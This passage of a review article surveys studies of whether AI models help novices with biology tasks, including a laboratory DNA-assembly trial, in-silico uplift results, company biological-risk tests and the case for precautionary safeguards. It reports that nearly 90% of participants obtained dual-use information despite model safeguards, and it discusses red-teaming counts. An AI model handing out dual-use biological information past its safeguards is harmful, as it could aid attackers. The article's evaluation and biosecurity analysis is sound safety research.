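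A later reanalysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), suggests that inexperience with lab work explains less of the failure than it first seemed to. In the DNA-assembly task it reexamined, participants had to choose the right pieces before doing any hands-on work, and a computer should be able to solve that problem.

The original analysis overstated how often people failed at the hands-on work, which made that work look like the main obstacle. It found that 60 of the 77 people with AI models requested materials, 56 requested the right ones, and 12 eventually succeeded, a success rate of 21% (12 of 56) for the hands-on part. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were correct. Notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 people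 with a plan that could have worked, so the success rate for the hands-on part was 41% (12 of 29).

Rodriguez and colleagues also read the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. They report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written prompts better. If so, a repeat of the trial might well find more uplift. But the 29 people who had a workable plan may have been better at lab work than the others, so the 41% may not apply to everyone. The models also weren't the only cause of the wrong choices, since Hong and colleagues report that people with only the internet requested correct materials at about the same rate.

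### Longer access and newer models

People gain much more from AI when the whole task takes place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with access to several AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Ten of the participants came from fields such as English and philosophy and answered questions over two months, alternating between working with and without the models. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and typically did one programming task each.

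Novices using AI models also beat experts on three of the four test sets for which expert scores were available. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and were not allowed to use AI models. Beating them on written questions doesn't mean that a novice could replace them in a laboratory. Scores were also low on one difficult virology test, where assisted novices scored 28% and experts 22%, according to Hindustan Times.

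The models alone often outscored the novices using them. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that people weren't getting the best out of the models. If they are right, uplift could grow as people learn to use AI better, even if the models don't improve. Nearly 90% of participants also reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. Not all of that information would count as unsafe under a developer's policy, but the finding suggests that refusals didn't greatly hinder ordinary people with plenty of time.

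The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares this study with the laboratory trial and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. That seems right for the models of 2025. Both studies used models from roughly the same period, so differences between the models are unlikely to explain much of the gap in uplift.

There is little evidence on newer models. In November 2026 the *Beam Model Technical Report* described a trial in which ten novices used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a rival model, to plan the reconstruction of a virus. Experts scored the plans on 14 indicators of whether they might work. Comparing Beam with another model instead of the internet makes sense for measuring what a new release adds to what people can already use. But the trial was very small, nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, and the developer, Reflection,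 says the study is not statistically significant. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models.

### What the tests leave out

Ho and Berg reviewed eight AI companies' biological-risk tests in June 2025, before the laboratory trial began. They concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop bioweapons.

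Part of the problem is that models had reached the top scores on most of the public question sets. A low score on such a test is reassuring, because a model that can't answer the questions is unlikely to help an attacker much, but a high score is ambiguous, because the questions leave out most of what makes the real work difficult. Red-teaming results are similar. If skilled testers couldn't get any unsafe answers from a model, that would be good evidence of safety, but 309 unsafe answers could represent a serious danger or very little.

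Companies also published too little about their other tests for outsiders to interpret the results. Anthropic, for example, set one threshold for concern at five times the score of people with only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so the threshold would be 125%, and Anthropic didn't say whether scores could exceed 100%. Revealing the range of a scale would do little to help a terrorist, though some secrecy is reasonable in this field. Ho and Berg found no published biological-risk tests from four of the eight companies.

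Their third criticism, that the tests ignore physical obstacles, is somewhat weaker now that the laboratory trial has measured hands-on work directly. However, the trial didn't test whether people could obtain a laboratory and materials. No ethical study could test every step together, so any estimate of the real danger must combine partial results with judgement.

### Precaution before proof

Despite these criticisms, Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely justified in applying stricter protections to Claude Opus 4, because the tests had made the danger plausible even though they hadn't proved it. OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent a precautionary High rating for similar reasons.

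In an essay for the research organisation METR (2026), Luca Righetti, who co-authored the laboratory trial, adds a practical reason to start work on safeguards before a trial proves the danger. The trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Safeguards also take months to develop, so a company that waited for proof before starting on them would leave its users with an unprotected model for months or have to delay its releases. Starting early also gives the company time to learn from customers which harmless questions the safeguards wrongly block.

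A critic could object that this reasoning can justify strict safeguards whatever studies find, since a worrying result is a reason to keep them and a reassuring one only shows that the study was too small or the models too old. Righetti partly answers this by urging companies to think in advance about which results would make safeguards necessary. He mentions an uplift of 15 percentage points as an example of a larger effect that would be easier to interpret now that the trial has shown how novices perform without AI. A company could also say in advance which results would persuade it to loosen its restrictions on dual-use questions.

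Righetti suggests running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies use for each release. In the meantime, a company might accept a somewhat higher risk for a few months if misuse is unlikely and it can still tighten safeguards after a bad result. This doesn't work for a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't take back the copies.
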